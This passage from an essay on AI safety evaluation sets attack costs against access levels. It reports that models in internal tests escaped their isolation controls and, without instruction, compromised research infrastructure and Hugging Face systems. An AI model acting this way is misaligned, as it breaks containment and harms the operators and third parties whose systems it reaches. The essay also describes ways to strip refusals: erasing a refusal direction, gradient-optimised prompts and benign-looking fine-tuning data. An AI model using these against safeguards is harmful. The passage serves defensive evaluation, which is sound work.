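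The third step often settles the matter, because a sensible attacker takes the cheapest route:

$$\min_A \big( G_A + C_A(M) \big)$$

Here $G_A$ is the cost of gaining access $A$. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Route | Gaining access | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $20 | $20,000 | $20,020 |
| Fine-tuning service | $100 | $500 | $600 |
| Stolen weights | $10,000,000 | $50 | $10,000,050 |
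| A comparable open model | $0 | $60 | $60 |

Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to attack this company's model, so it should set the bar. Raising the cost of a fine-tuning attack to $20,000 would help a great deal, but raising it further would achieve little because attackers would switch to text. At these prices, making the model resist someone who has stolen it would be pointless, and the company would do better to spend the money on preventing theft.

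The last row matters if the open model can cause the same harm, because attackers would then start with that model. The company may still want to prevent misuse of its own service, but doing so is unlikely to reduce total harm much.

These estimates are rough, especially the cost of theft, so an evaluator should try a range of values. If the cheapest route stays the same when the theft estimate changes by a factor of a hundred, a precise figure is unnecessary. For severe harm, more expensive routes also matter, since a state might pay the ten million dollars.

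### The refusal finding in four settings

Suppose a company discovers that its new chat model stops refusing harmful requests when someone erases one direction from its activations. The company should respond to this finding differently in each of the following cases.

If the company sells only text access, customers cannot erase the refusal direction, so the bar is text access, with a budget that reflects the service's monitoring. The evaluator should search for prompts using gradients and open stand-in models, and can use the steering result to guide the search by checking whether each candidate prompt weakens the refusal direction, even when the model still refuses. If a thorough search finds nothing, the company can release the model where only ordinary risks are involved and keep the steering finding open as a warning. If the model could give serious help with a biological weapon, the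 evaluator should add a second bar for theft of the model, which the company would have to meet mainly through security.

A fine-tuning service makes the finding more urgent, because training could in principle have much the same effect as the erasure. A customer with an ordinary account, a limited number of jobs and data that passes the filters sets the bar. The evaluator should attack through the real service and include harmless-looking datasets. If such a customer can remove refusals with little effort, the company can restrict the service to vetted customers, test each tuned model before deployment or switch the service off. Switching it off lowers the bar only once the company has also retired the existing tuned models.

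For an open release, the finding is a confirmed failure because anyone who downloads the model can repeat the edit at negligible cost. Retraining the model to resist that edit would probably not prevent fine-tuning from removing the refusals. The company should therefore ignore refusals when deciding whether to release. It should measure what the model can do without them after a skilled attacker with a realistic budget has trained it, and compare the result with the best open alternative. If the additional harm is small, the release may be fine. If it is large, the company can remove dangerous material from the training data and test again, or keep the weights closed. Under the EU code, one acceptable measure is to start without public weights and widen access in stages.

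The fourth company uses the model only internally. Its researchers can edit the model's activations directly, so it is no surprise that they can remove its refusals. It matters more whether the model can stop refusing during normal work, when nobody is attacking it. A long task, a web page or the model's own reasoning might put it in a state that has the same effect as the researchers' edits.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes serious harm without an outside attacker. It reports that models in internal hacking tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to test their full abilities. Testing under harsher conditions than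 expected in use can therefore add risk, so an evaluator who removes refusals from a capable agent needs stronger containment than the finished product would.

For the internal model, the budget is the volume of work instead of an attacker's effort. The evaluator can sample real sessions, measure the refusal direction whenever the model faces something it should refuse, and check what the model does next. A weak refusal direction alone does not indicate a failure, since harmless requests routinely produce one. If 3,000 relevant sessions contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the 95% confidence level. A company that runs a million such sessions a month could therefore see up to 1,000 failures a month. It should limit what the model can do in each session instead of relying on the low rate.

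Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. The code defines "use" to include use by the developer, and signatories must judge the risks acceptable before they proceed with it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine internal deployment, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

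### Reporting results by access level

The latent-trained Llama shows why Mishra and colleagues want separate results for text and steering. Averaging its 0% under the "Here" attack with its 91% under steering gives 45.5%, which is accurate for neither a text service nor an open release. Reporting only the maximum, 91%, would make the model look almost as weak as the ordinary version at 99%, although customers with only text access would find the two very different.

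A report for the closed text service might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Access and budget | Failures | Who has this access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: 10,000 attempts, up to 50 turns | 0 of 500 requests | Every customer | Meets the bar |
| Text optimised with gradients, same length limit | 3 of 500 | Customers, if someone steals the weights or a good stand-in exists | Add a filter and retest |
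| Fine-tuning: 128 examples, 16 steps | 460 of 500 | Nobody outside the company | Retest before opening any such service |
| Erasing the refusal direction at every layer | 490 of 500 | Staff with access to internals | Keep as a warning, restrict internal tools |

The decision column should stay separate from the results because the decisions also depend on how the model is deployed. If the company later published the weights, the last two rows would become failures even though the results would be the same.

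Each row also needs to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings. For the first row, the assumptions might include the model version, the absence of prefilling and logit bias, and monitoring that catches at least 1% of attempts. If the catch rate falls to 0.1%, the same 100 accounts allow 100,000 attempts, and the company has to run the text test again with ten times as many attempts.
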